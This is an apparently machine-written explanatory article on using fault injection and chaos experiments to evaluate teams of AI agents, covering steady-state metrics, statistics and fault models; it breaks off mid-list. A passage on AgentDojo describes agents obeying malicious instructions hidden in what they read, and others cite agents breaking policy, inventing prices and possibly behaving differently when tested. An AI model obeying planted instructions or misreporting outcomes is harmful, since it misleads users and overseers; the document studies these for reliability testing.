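# Fault injection and chaos experiments for evaluating multi-agent AI

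## Fault injection, chaos engineering and teams of AI agents

Fault injection means testing a computer system by deliberately breaking something at a chosen point and recording what happens. Chaos engineering developed later, at Netflix and other large internet companies. Engineers inject faults into a whole running service and run this as an experiment, with a prediction, a comparison group and limits on the harm. Since 2025, researchers have been applying both methods to teams of AI agents. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, memory and a goal, so it can take actions as well as answer questions.

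### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. The usual definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A fault causes an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. A failure is wrong service that someone outside the system can see. For example, if a worn disk in an online shop garbles one digit of a stored price, the bad disk is the fault and the wrong price in the database is the error. The failure happens when a customer buys the item and pays the wrong amount.

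The wrong price may never reach a customer. Perhaps nobody orders the item before the nightly update overwrites the price, or the shop keeps a second copy of its price list and notices the mismatch. Avizienis and colleagues stress that many errors never become visible outside the system, either because it never needs the damaged part of its state or because some redundancy, planned or accidental, compensates for the error. When a component does fail, a component that depends on it receives bad service, which can cause new errors there. A list of everything that could break is therefore little help in predicting how a service will hold up, because that depends on how the parts fit together. Finding out usually requires breaking something deliberately.

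Hardware engineers have long injected faults with high voltages, heat and electromagnetic pulses. Software testers use fault injection mainly to make a program run its error-handling code, which normal use seldom reaches.

### How Netflix came to break its own service

Netflix began moving from its own data center to Amazon's cloud in 2008, expecting fewer outages. Casey Rosenthal, who later built the company's chaos engineering team, recalls in *What Chaos Engineering Is and Isn't* that reliability did not improve, because the rented machines often disappeared and disrupted the service. Netflix responded with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down live machines at random. *The Netflix Simian Army* (Netflix, 2011) compared it to puncturing your own tire in the driveway every Sunday afternoon, so that you know the spare is inflated and remember how to fit it. For the same reason, Netflix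 ran Chaos Monkey during business hours, with engineers standing by.

Losing one machine is a small event. On December 24, 2012, a failure in Amazon's load balancers, which route requests to machines, left Netflix customers unable to choose a video and start it. Netflix then wanted to rehearse the loss of an entire Amazon region. Amazon had other customers there and would not switch a region off, so Netflix simulated the loss by sending its traffic to other regions, in exercises it named Chaos Kong. (Netflix was not alone in this: Amazon had been staging deliberate failures of its own, under the name GameDay, since 2003.)

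The most commonly cited evidence that simulating outages helps comes from an Amazon outage in September 2015. *How Netflix Adopted the New Mindset of Software Failure as the Rule* (Cameron, 2018) reports that other well-known companies lost several hours while Netflix lost a few minutes, and attributes the difference to Netflix's simulated outages. But this is evidence from one company on one day, and Netflix also ran copies of its services in three regions, so the simulations cannot account for the whole difference.

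Random shutdowns also had a limit. Hochstein (2018), in *What I've learned doing chaos at Netflix*, describes joining the company after Chaos Monkey had already exposed the weaknesses that come from losing single machines. Engineers there had also built a tool that made chosen calls between services fail, either for one customer account or for a share of customer traffic, such as 10%. But when the graphs changed after an injected failure, nobody could tell whether the failure was the cause. Netflix addressed this with controlled experiments, which are the main thing chaos engineering adds to fault injection.

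### The principles

*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017), a paper by Netflix engineers, gave the practice its academic form. It defines chaos engineering as experimenting on a distributed system, which runs across many machines, to build confidence that the system can cope with turbulent conditions in production (the live service with real users). The paper lists four principles.

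- **Build a hypothesis around steady state.** Steady state is the normal range of a measurable output of the whole system. Engineers predict that it will hold in spite of the fault.
- **Vary real-world events.** Machines die, disks fill up and other services send malformed replies, so the experiments should include such things. The paper cites a study that traced 92% of catastrophic system failures to the mishandling of errors that were not fatal in themselves.
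- **Run experiments in production.** Netflix could not build a full copy of its own system to test on, and even a full copy would lack real customers.
- **Automate experiments to run continuously.** Engineers at Netflix changed the system hundreds of times a day, and each change wears away some of the confidence from last month's result.

The current *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a public statement last updated in March 2019, adds a fifth principle, which is to minimize the blast radius (the users, data, money or systems that an experiment could harm). This follows from the third principle, because anyone who experiments on paying customers should take some care over how many are exposed and for how long.

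### An experiment in four steps

Basiri and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a hypothetical case. Netflix has a bookmarks service that records where each viewer stopped watching. Streaming is not supposed to depend on it. If the service goes down, the interface can start the video from the beginning, which is annoying but doesn't stop people from watching.

The engineers start by defining steady state. Netflix measures it by the number of videos customers start each second. This number tracks whether people can find something and watch it, which is what the company cares about, and it follows a regular daily curve.

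Then they pick a small percentage of users, divide them into a control group and an experimental group, and hypothesize that video starts will be about equal in the two groups.

Next they introduce a fault that makes all of the experimental group's requests to the bookmarks service fail, while the control group's requests go through as usual.

Finally, the engineers try to disprove the hypothesis by looking for a difference between the groups. If the number of video starts falls among users without bookmarks but holds steady among the others, the supposedly optional bookmark service is necessary, perhaps because the code that should start the video from the beginning never runs. If the groups don't differ, the engineers have somewhat more reason to believe that streaming works without the bookmark service.

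The experiment needs a control group because the number of video starts rises and falls throughout the day. A dip at midnight is evidence of a problem only if the control group doesn't dip too. Similar results in both groups can also mislead, because an experiment that injects too little failure can't show whether there is a vulnerability. Hochstein warns of this, and also that injecting too much failure harms customers unnecessarily.

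### What an experiment can discover

In O'Reilly's *Chaos engineering*, Netflix's chaos team argues that an experiment generates new knowledge, whereas a test checks a property that somebody already had in mind. The book supports this with an invented outage in which every part behaves sensibly and each service could have passed all its own tests. A phone regains its signal and sends several hundred queued requests, which all reach one machine. The machine answers from its cache, so its workload drops. The scaling software treats the low workload as spare capacity and shuts the machine down. Its work moves to other machines, which are shut down in the same way. Users who notice the degraded service keep reloading, and eventually the whole system stops.

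Some practitioners go further and say that chaos experiments find "unknown unknowns". Meiklejohn (2022), in *What is Chaos Engineering?*, objects that anyone who injects a fault must already have thought of it, so only its effect is unknown. I think this is right at least in the sense that an experiment can reveal unexpected consequences, but not a kind of event that nobody chose to inject. Even the runaway shutdown in the book would stay hidden until somebody decided to send a burst of repeated requests.

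Chaos experiments don't replace ordinary testing. *Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2024), a review of 96 academic and industry sources, concludes that the two complement each other because conventional tests confirm that a system works under expected conditions, while chaos experiments examine how it behaves when parts of it fail. There is no point in running an experiment that is sure to end badly, and the O'Reilly book advises fixing known weaknesses first.

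### A purchasing team of four agents

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that pass each other messages, results or shared files to get work done. Software development is a common use. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, describe systems in which specialized agents divide up the planning, coding, reviewing and testing. ("LLM" stands for large language model.)

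A simpler example is a hypothetical company that uses four agents for purchasing. A planner takes requests from staff and divides up the work. A supplier researcher finds vendors and collects quotes. A buyer drafts each order, a checker decides whether to approve it, and the buyer places the approved orders.

The office needs 200 chairs and has $27,000 to spend. The researcher finds two vendors. Northfield charges $130 a chair. Harlow charges $120 a chair on orders of 500 or more and $150 on smaller orders. The right answer is Northfield, for $26,000.

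Suppose the end of the researcher's message to the buyer is lost in transit, so the message stops after "Harlow charges $120 a chair". This loss is the fault, but the message still looks complete. The buyer concludes that Harlow will supply the chairs for $24,000, which is the error, and drafts an order. If the checker looks up Harlow's own quote, it can stop the order. If it works only from the buyer's draft, it sees a total well under budget and approves the order, and the failure occurs when an invoice arrives for $30,000.

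Teams of agents differ from web services mainly in how they handle incomplete messages. Programs usually exchange data in fixed formats, so the receiving program can often detect a missing piece and raise an error. Netflix's automated platform for chaos experiments could inject only error replies and delays, but these were enough to imitate many faults. As Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments*, a large number of problems inside a service reach its callers as one or the other. Agents coordinate in ordinary language, where half a message often still reads as a complete one, so the receiving agent finds it plausible and continues with its task.

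The difference is one of degree, since ordinary software can also return a wrong number in the right format. The O'Reilly book includes machines that misreport their own state among the events worth studying. But a format check gives a web service some protection, and there is no equivalent check for a sentence about chairs. Seyedghorban and colleagues note that diagnosis may mean tracing a wrong final result back to a constraint that an agent missed much earlier, or to a reply that misdirected the work without anyone noticing.

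Agents also complicate the comparison between groups, because the same task can unfold differently each time they attempt it. Seyedghorban and colleagues built a tool that records a task without a fault and then repeats it with one. They tried it on ChatDev, a system of agents that write software together, running each of 30 programming tasks five times per condition. Delaying one early message between agents by one second lengthened the job by 59.2 seconds on average. In a minimal two-agent demonstration, the same delay added about 1.3 seconds.

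ChatDev's average slowdown needs some caution. The median slowdown was only 6.6 seconds, so a minority of very slow runs must account for much of the average. Some of the slowdown may also be due to chance, since ChatDev's running time can vary without any fault.

### The 2025 proposal

*Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, 2025) proposes applying chaos engineering to teams of language-model agents. The paper is a plan for PhD research at Tilburg University and contains no experiments on agents. Owotogbe presented it in a five-minute talk at a doctoral symposium.

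Owotogbe planned to study how engineers can systematically apply the principles of chaos engineering to make such teams robust and reliable. The first stage would establish whether existing practices can be adapted, using the published literature and open-source chaos tools to catalog the ways agent teams fail. The second would develop a framework for modeling those failures and running experiments, in simulation and in real deployments, to learn how far the method helps with systems already in use. In the last stage, Owotogbe wanted to work with the consulting firm Deloitte to find out whether auditors could use chaos experiments to certify an agent team as robust.

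When the paper was written, only the literature review was complete. This is the same review of 96 sources that found that chaos engineering complements testing. The PhD is expected to finish in December 2028.

The plan's measurements and its use of sandboxes show how much chaos engineering still has to be adapted for teams of AI agents. The proposed measurements include response time, error rates, and processor and memory use, all familiar from web services. All of these could look normal while the buyer ordered the wrong chairs. The plan also lists fault detection rates and effects on the business, which are more relevant to that kind of failure. It would isolate failures in sandboxes, closed environments where they can do no outside damage. This is prudent, but it gives up some of the realism that Netflix sought by experimenting on its live service.

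Other researchers have gone ahead without the framework. The benchmark *ReliabilityBench* (January 2026) subjects language-model agents to configurable sets of faults that imitate problems in production, and describes itself as the first systematic use of chaos engineering to evaluate such agents. *MA-Mesh* (November 2026) applies chaos engineering to teams of agents. One of its scenarios abruptly stops an agent, as a crash or network failure might. Another alters the prompts for every call an agent makes to its language model. A third corrupts the messages between agents, to imitate both transmission errors and material that an agent has made up. A compound scenario combines all three.

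## Steady state: defining normal behaviour for a group of agents

Crashing an agent or garbling its messages is an experiment only if someone has first predicted how the group will behave despite the fault. Chaos engineers make this prediction about the system's steady state, or normal behaviour, which Netflix could track by counting video starts. A group of agents that handles 40 purchasing requests a day has no measure as convenient, and its results vary even on days when nothing breaks.

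### Measuring at the boundary

*LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025) defines a steady state as a measured value paired with a threshold. The paper presents a tool that plans and runs chaos experiments on cloud software. The tool reads the current value before setting the threshold, so that the healthy system passes. Without this step, engineers could blame the injected fault for a problem that was already there. For the purchasing team, the steady state could be that at least 90% of routine requests end in a correct order within two hours.

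Basiri and colleagues want to measure steady state at the system's boundary, where users interact with it, because internal measurements can look bad while the service is fine. Suppose a Netflix service loses its cache and requests data from the original source instead. Response times and load go up, but viewers notice nothing. Anyone who judged the result by processor load would record a failure, even though the fallback worked. Netflix engineers still watch internal measurements and may use them to stop an experiment early, but they don't write the hypothesis about them.

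The purchasing team's boundary is where orders reach vendors and money leaves the company's account. The share of orders that the checker approves is measured inside that boundary, so it could stay at 95% all week even if the checker were approving orders for the wrong chairs.

Engineers should also define the steady state before the experiment. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of chaos engineering practice, concludes that teams must fix and agree on their steady-state hypotheses beforehand. Each agent run produces dozens of numbers, such as messages sent, tools called and minutes taken, and some will hold steady whatever the fault does. Engineers who choose among them after the run can easily, without meaning to, pick the ones that make the system look resilient.

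### Runs that look normal and are wrong

The number of videos started drops when customers can't watch, but the number of orders placed per day doesn't drop when the orders are wrong, because a wrong order counts as much as a right one.

*ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) measured how often single agents go wrong without visible signs. Its software sits between an agent and its tools, and can make a tool refuse calls, respond slowly, hang, return obvious garbage or return a slightly wrong value. Three OpenAI models attempted five small tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill, three times under each fault, for a total of 225 runs. Iannillo compared the answers with fault-free baselines, and a person verified the labels. A run that finished with a different answer without reporting a problem was classed as SILENT-DIFF.

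Slow tools did no harm in any of 45 runs. Obvious garbage from a tool spoiled only 8 of 45, because the agents usually ignored the tool and worked out the answer themselves. Slightly wrong values led to a confident wrong answer in 24 of 45 runs, according to the paper's table (the text gives 26). The tasks were tiny and the models are now old, but monitoring speed, crashes and error messages would not have caught any of those 24 runs.

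A tool can also report success when nothing has happened. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes a fault that blocks a change to an airline reservation while the tool still replies "success". The agent may then tell the customer that the flight has changed, and only the stored reservation shows otherwise. Steady state for the purchasing team therefore has to be defined by correct orders and measured from vendors' records and the company's accounts, because the agents' own reports can be wrong in the same way.

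### Task success, cost and safety invariants

Correct orders are a measure of task success. A company might also care about the cost of each request, in money and computing, and its delay. It will have safety invariants too, which are conditions that must hold in every run whatever the task result, such as "no payment without approval". A fault can affect one of these without affecting the others. The table shows how this could happen when the purchasing team tries to buy its 200 chairs.

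| What goes wrong | Task success | Cost and delay | "No payment without approval" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end of the researcher's message goes missing, and the checker sees only the buyer's draft | Breaks: chairs from Harlow for $30,000 | Normal time and computing cost | Holds |
| A vendor's website keeps timing out | Holds | Breaks: 40 lookups in place of 2, and the order goes out a day late | Holds |
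| The checker crashes, and the buyer orders without an answer | Holds: chairs from Northfield for $26,000 | Normal, or slightly faster | Breaks |
| The checker crashes, and the buyer waits | Breaks: no chairs | Breaks | Holds |

The company needs to measure the invariant as well as task success and speed. Without the invariant, the buyer that skips approval would look like a small improvement, and a team that never buys anything would still satisfy the invariant.

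Benchmarks of single agents show both kinds of disagreement. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) includes 165 office tasks with explicit prohibitions. Agents respected all the prohibitions in 91.2% of 2,640 runs but met every requirement in only 66.8%. In most of the failures, therefore, the agents left work undone or did it badly, which a check for forbidden actions would not detect.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found the opposite problem in *Beyond Task Completion* when they reexamined runs that counted as successes on *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service. Depending on the model and the type of business, between 27% and 78% of these successes involved a violation, such as breaking company policy or making up a price. When they also required compliance, GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%. Mistral-Large-3's fell from 68% to 16%, which put it behind Kimi-K2-Thinking,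 which it had previously beaten.

Violation rates depend heavily on which rules count. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs with perfect scores, but the most common violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which most companies could tolerate. A reasonable test for a safety invariant is whether the company would shut down the agents over a single breach.

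Invariants should be kept out of averaged scores. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) combines several measurements, including consistency and resistance to faults, into one reliability score but leaves safety out, because otherwise an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would score very well. Steady state allows variation within a tolerated range, whereas an invariant must hold in every run, including fault-free ones.

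### Success every time

A success rate of 92% could mean that the team fails at the same few requests every time, or that it occasionally fails at any of them. *τ-bench* introduced a measure that separates the two, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which is the chance that all k independent runs of a task succeed, averaged across tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out a successful attempt, but not a task like buying chairs, where each attempt can place a real order.

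Suppose a tester runs each task n times and c of those runs succeed. The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of a items. With 8 successes in 10 runs of one task, pass^2 is 28 ÷ 45, or 62%, while pass@2 is 98%.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) tested a range of models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and completed 47.5% of tasks in all 20 runs, a measure called pass^20. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%, so its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of runs, but its pass^20 was only 10.9%, and on 78% of the tasks it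 sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

A team's normal success rate affects how much testers can learn from each run of a chaos experiment. One failure under an injected fault is suspicious if the team has completed the same request correctly 20 times out of 20, but means almost nothing if it normally succeeds half the time. Testers could therefore use only requests that the team always gets right, though these will tend to be the easy ones.

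### The reliability surface

*ReliabilityBench* extends pass^k to a reliability surface, R(k, ε, λ), which is the average pass^k when testers change the wording of the request to degree ε and inject faults into tool calls at intensity λ. R(1, 0, 0) is an ordinary benchmark score. At ε = 0.1, the changes are mild, such as synonyms and reordered conditions. At ε = 0.2, testers also add irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections partway through. At λ = 0.2, roughly 15–20% of tool calls go wrong. An engineer who needs 90% reliability could use the region where R stays above 0.9 to see how much stress the agent can take before it leaves steady state.

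The experiment covered a small part of this surface, with k = 2, three levels of ε and two of λ. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both long superseded, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The experiment tested each model as a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and as a Reflexion agent, which also reflects on its failures. This took 480 runs per model, and another 320 runs compared types of fault, for a total of 1,280. All the agents worked alone, so the results are evidence about a method that could be applied to teams, and only indirectly about teams.

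Changing the wording had a clear effect. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% between ε = 0 and ε = 0.2, which is 155 successes in 160 runs against 141. That gap is about three standard errors if the runs are independent. (A standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in an estimate.)

The paper also concludes that ReAct holds up better under stress than the more complicated Reflexion, but the evidence is weak. With the original wording, ReAct succeeded in 78 of 80 runs and Reflexion in 77. At ε = 0.2, they succeeded in 72 and 69. The largest gap is in recovery from injected faults, where ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). If the two designs were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in eight. The 95% confidence interval for the 13.5-point difference runs from about 3 points in Reflexion's favor to 31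 points in ReAct's.

Even that is generous, because the calculation treats 99 faults as independent when they came from the same 20 tasks. The counts also include only explicit errors, such as timeouts, and not faults that silently altered a tool's data. The finding that rate limits do the most damage is no firmer, since 75 of 80 runs succeeded with rate limits, compared with 77 of 80 with a mixture of faults. All 1,280 runs cost less than $10 in total, so a much larger experiment would have been affordable.

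### Matched clean runs

Netflix compares two random groups of customers. Testers working with agents can make a closer comparison by pairing each faulted run with a clean run that has the same task, agents and settings but no fault. The clean run's messages should still pass unchanged through the injection software, so that any delay the software adds affects both runs.

The wording of the request must also be the same in the clean and faulted runs. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) measured how much scores vary between runs for three commercially hosted models. Rerunning identical prompts gave differences with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.1 points, while changing the prompts gave standard deviations of 5 to 21 points. Rewording the request between runs could therefore easily have a larger effect than the fault.

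Agents' results can vary when they repeat an identical task, particularly when they take many steps. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs on programming tasks. The success rate from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used.

Matched runs allow testers to set aside tasks that the team would have failed anyway. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, do this for communication faults with a measure called clean-conditional loss:

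clean-conditional loss = (faulted runs that fail although their clean twin succeeds) ÷ (faulted runs whose clean twin succeeds)

Suppose the purchasing team gets 100 requests, each with a clean run and a faulted run. It completes 92 correctly in the clean runs. Of those 92, it fails 7 when the fault is present, so the loss is 7 ÷ 92, or 7.6%. It also completes 2 of the other 8 requests in the faulted runs, so its success rate in those runs is 87%.

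The loss is hard to interpret by itself, because it won't be zero even for a fault that does nothing. If the team ran the same 100 requests again without a fault, its behavior might vary enough to fail 4 of the 92 it had completed before, a loss of 4.3%. Testers can estimate this background loss with a second set of clean runs. Alternatively, they can use McNemar's test, which compares the number of pairs that got worse with the number that got better, here 7 against 2. A fault with no effect would produce a split at least this lopsided about 18% of the time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the same test to compare how many tasks an agent solves consistently in different settings.

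Testers must also confirm that each scheduled fault took effect. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) reports that 55 of 450 runs scheduled to receive a fault never got one, for example because the agent made no tool call. In *ChaosLLM*, the agents answered correctly in 15 of the 45 runs with a hanging tool, but they never called the tool in any of those 15. This is evidence that agents can sometimes do without a calculator, but it doesn't show that they can cope with one that hangs. The formula above counts only faults that took effect. Because an agent's behavior can determine whether it encounters the fault, reporting the result for all scheduled runs is also worthwhile.

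Some researchers remove the randomness altogether. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records every tool response in a clean run, then replays the responses with one of them changed. Once the agent makes calls that aren't in the recording, the tools run live. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) used software that makes a model produce the same output for the same input, and all 630 synthetic conversations it reran came out identical. Removing randomness makes it much easier to trace a difference to the fault, but an experiment still needs just as many different tasks, because repeating an identical run adds no information.

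### When no difference is found

Finding no significant difference between runs with and without a fault does not show that steady state held, because the experiment may be too small to detect the change. Suppose the company runs its team 50 times with the fault and 50 times without. If the fault lowers the success rate from 92% to 87%, a statistical test will miss the drop about seven times in eight.

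The number of runs needed to detect that fall follows from a standard formula. Conventionally, testers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and ask for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. These choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84:

runs per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.92 × 0.08 + 0.87 × 0.13) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 586

A slightly more exact calculation gives 589, so the experiment needs about 590 independent runs per group, or 1,180 in total. Matching can reduce this. If 7% of pairs get worse and 2% get better, as in the example above, about 280 pairs are enough.

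The runs have to be independent. Ten runs each of 59 requests are not 590 independent runs, because runs of the same request tend to succeed or fail together. Using the same requests in both groups cancels out differences in difficulty. But a fault may ruin only the orders from one kind of vendor, and finding out how common that is requires a greater variety of requests.

Showing that steady state held requires a different test. The company first decides how large a fall in the success rate it can tolerate. At 40 requests a day, a margin of 5 percentage points means accepting up to two more failed orders daily. After the experiment, the company calculates a confidence interval for the change in the success rate. It can conclude that steady state held only if the whole interval lies above −5 points. If the normal success rate is 92% and the fault has no effect, the company needs about 460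 runs per group for an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion. A margin of 2 points requires about 2,900.

Woo and colleagues used equivalence margins to study how the presentation of a tool error affects a model's next action. Before collecting data, they decided to treat two presentations as equivalent if the share of correct actions differed by less than 5 points. In one comparison among smaller models, deleting the failed tool call from the conversation lowered that share by 3.8 points (interval 3.2 to 4.5). The difference is almost certainly real, but it is small enough for the two presentations to count as equivalent.

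Their paper also includes a comparison that was too small to show much. They tested a coding agent with and without their error-handling software on six tasks in which nothing went wrong. The software appeared to make no difference, but the interval around the estimated 8-point fall ran from a fall of 50 points to a rise of 25.

Experimenters have to set the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they can always find one that the results satisfy. The margin should depend on how much harm failures would do. Two extra mistakes a day may be acceptable when the agents handle office chairs but not when they handle medicines.

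### When no violations are found

Safety invariants allow no violations, but a limited number of runs can't show that the violation rate is zero. Suppose the purchasing team completes 3,000 independent runs under some fault and never pays without approval. If the true violation rate were p, the chance of seeing no violations would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. So the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, the 95% upper limit after zero violations in n independent runs is roughly 3 ÷ n.

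That may not be very reassuring, because at 40 orders a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 15 unapproved payments a year if the fault were always present. Bringing the limit down to 1 in a million would take 3 million runs without a violation. The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the experiment. The rate could be higher for a different fault, or for the same fault in real use if the agents behave differently when tested.

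Some invariants are better enforced in ordinary code than checked through repeated runs. For example, the company's payment system could refuse any payment that has no matching approval record. Engineers could inspect and test this rule directly, and the agents' behavior would matter much less. Repeated runs are most useful for conditions that code cannot enforce this way, such as "never mislead a vendor about a competitor's price".

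### Who decides whether a run succeeded

All of these calculations assume that someone can tell a good run from a bad one. The simplest way is to check the final state by comparing the stored records after the run with what the task required. *ReliabilityBench* does this with code. In one travel task, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a passenger named Bob, and the code checks that Bob has a confirmed reservation on the right flight.

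Such a check is fast and always returns the same result for the same records, but it covers only what its author thought to include. As described, this one would also pass an agent that booked Bob on both the cheap flight and the expensive one. Li and colleagues also check for side effects, so an agent fails if it makes an extra change. The expected answers can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

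Some questions can't be answered from the records, such as whether the planner gave an employee an honest explanation for a late order. For these, researchers often ask another language model to read the transcript and judge. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge and had people check a random sample of 150 of its judgments. They confirmed 134 (89%). The sample seems to consist only of errors that GPT-5 had reported, so it can't be used to estimate how many errors GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 was also one of the three models under evaluation, and it did best on most measures of compliance.

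Mazumder and Lia use fixed rules to decide pass or fail, and use a model only to describe how an agent responded, for example whether it noticed the fault. They compared the model's labels with two people's labels using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. On these questions, the model agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. Kappa ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 between the model and each person, and from 0.66 to 0.85 between the two people.

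That level of accuracy can be enough for estimating a success rate, but not for detecting rare violations. Suppose the purchasing team violates an invariant once in 1,000 runs, and a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of good runs. In 3,000 runs there would be about 3 real violations and 30 false alarms. People could review all 33, but they would also need to read a sample of the runs the judge passed, since a missed violation does more harm than a false alarm.

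A language model can also write the steady-state check instead of acting as the judge. In *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering*, models write the check as a small program whose result determines whether the system passes. The purchasing company could have a model draft code that checks every payment against an earlier approval for the same order and amount. Engineers could then read the code and try it on a few deliberately bad orders before injecting any faults.

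## Choosing which faults to inject

Once the company has defined steady state for its purchasing team, it has to choose which faults to inject. A fault model is a list of the faults that testers may inject, with the place, type, duration and frequency of each. For example, the supplier researcher's price lookup (place) could return a price that is 20% too low (type), on one call (duration), in one request out of 50 (frequency).

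Engineers usually distinguish three types of fault by duration, and *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* applies this distinction to agents' tools. A permanent fault, like an expired password, recurs on every call until somebody repairs it. A transient fault, like a dropped connection, is brief and goes away by itself. An intermittent fault comes and goes in bursts, like a vendor's website that fails whenever it is busy.

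How long a fault lasts can determine whether a defense seems to work. Mazumder and Lia tested software that automatically retries failed tool calls. With Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest of their agents, passes on timeouts rose from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. Passes on refused permissions rose by the same amount, although retrying rarely overcomes a refusal. This is probably because each fault affected only one call, so the retry reached a working tool. Retrying would not have helped if the refusal had been permanent.

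### Faults that announce themselves and faults that don't

Faults can enter a single agent in at least four places: the model's weights, the model's reply, the calls the agent makes to its tools, and the results those tools return. The table gives an obvious and a hidden fault for each place, using the order for 200 chairs as an example.

| Where the fault enters | Announces itself | Doesn't announce itself |
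|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The buyer's model repeats one word until it reaches its length limit | The model writes a fluent order for 20 chairs |
| Model's reply | The company that hosts the model returns a server error | The reply stops early, at the end of a sentence |
| Tool call | The ordering tool rejects a call with a missing field | The tool accepts a call with the wrong delivery address |
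| Tool result | The price lookup times out | The lookup returns $104 for Northfield's $130 chair |

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) injects four faults. Three produce an error that the agent can read: a timeout, a missing tool and a rejected argument. In the fourth, the call succeeds and returns the right type of value with the wrong content, such as a number that is off by 20 to 60 percent. *RITE* (2026), a benchmark for online shopping agents, concentrates on faults like the fourth, where a tool's output fits the expected format but is wrong.

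Hidden faults also occur without anyone injecting them. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audits ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools, and argues that the tool isn't always the only cause of a failure. It recommends that the software connecting tools to agents pass on the tools' known limitations.

In multi-agent systems, faults can also enter through the messages between agents, which *MAS-FIRE* (2026) and Zhou and colleagues include in their fault models. An attacker could deliberately cause faults at any of these points, but the fault model for a chaos experiment normally covers accidental ones.

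### Model weights

A hardware fault can change one of a model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine its output. Modern graphics processors can correct a single wrong bit, so Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight and left them flipped for the whole run. They made 6,814 runs of 218 tasks, and more than 4,300 of those runs had a fault.

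The most obvious symptom was a "token storm", in which the model repeats one token (a word or part of a word) until it reaches its length limit. Token storms occurred in 11.3% of Qwen3.6-27B's faulted runs on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The agent could not recover from them because AgentDojo ends a run when the model's turn contains no valid action. Malformed tool calls appeared in 11.0% of the faulted runs. The agent still completed its task in about a quarter of those, because it noticed that nothing had changed or compared its call with the tool's required format.

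On a set of smart-home tasks, the share of correct answers fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, while the model's average output length rose by 51%, so measuring only correct answers would have missed much of the effect. Across the benchmarks, runs with token storms accounted for 96% of the extra output, so a simple limit on output length would curb most of the increase.

Other damaged models stayed fluent and made valid calls with the wrong content, such as a misread number or a report to the wrong recipient. Rubey and colleagues give examples of these errors but don't count them, so their frequency is unknown.

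A random flip can also affect security. AgentDojo hides malicious instructions in the material that agents read and measures how often the agents obey them. On average, the flips hardly changed this rate for Qwen3.6-27B (32.7% without a fault and 32.5% with one). But when the researchers took one flip that had caused the agent to obey such an instruction and repeated it across the whole benchmark, the attacks' success rate rose from 31% to 43%, while the agent's success at its ordinary tasks went from 56% to 58%. The researchers picked this flip because it had done harm, so the result shows that such flips exist but is little evidence of how common they are. It also shows that an average over thousands of random faults can hide a serious one.

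### The model's reply

Most agents reach their language model by sending a web request to the company that hosts it. The reply can come back late, cut short or not at all. AgentChaos's *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* presents a tool that imitates these faults without changing the agent's code. This works because agents built with very different software all send their requests in much the same way. The project's code page, IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*, and its documentation describe an experiment as follows.

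1. The tester adds a line to the test script that names a fault, such as a single truncated reply. This line puts a wrapper around the function that sends web requests.
2. The agent starts its task and asks its model for the next step. The wrapper forwards the request and collects the model's real reply.
3. The wrapper checks whether this call fits the fault's target and schedule. The target is either the reply's text or the tool call inside it. The schedule can be the first matching call, the first three, every one, or each with a probability of 30%.
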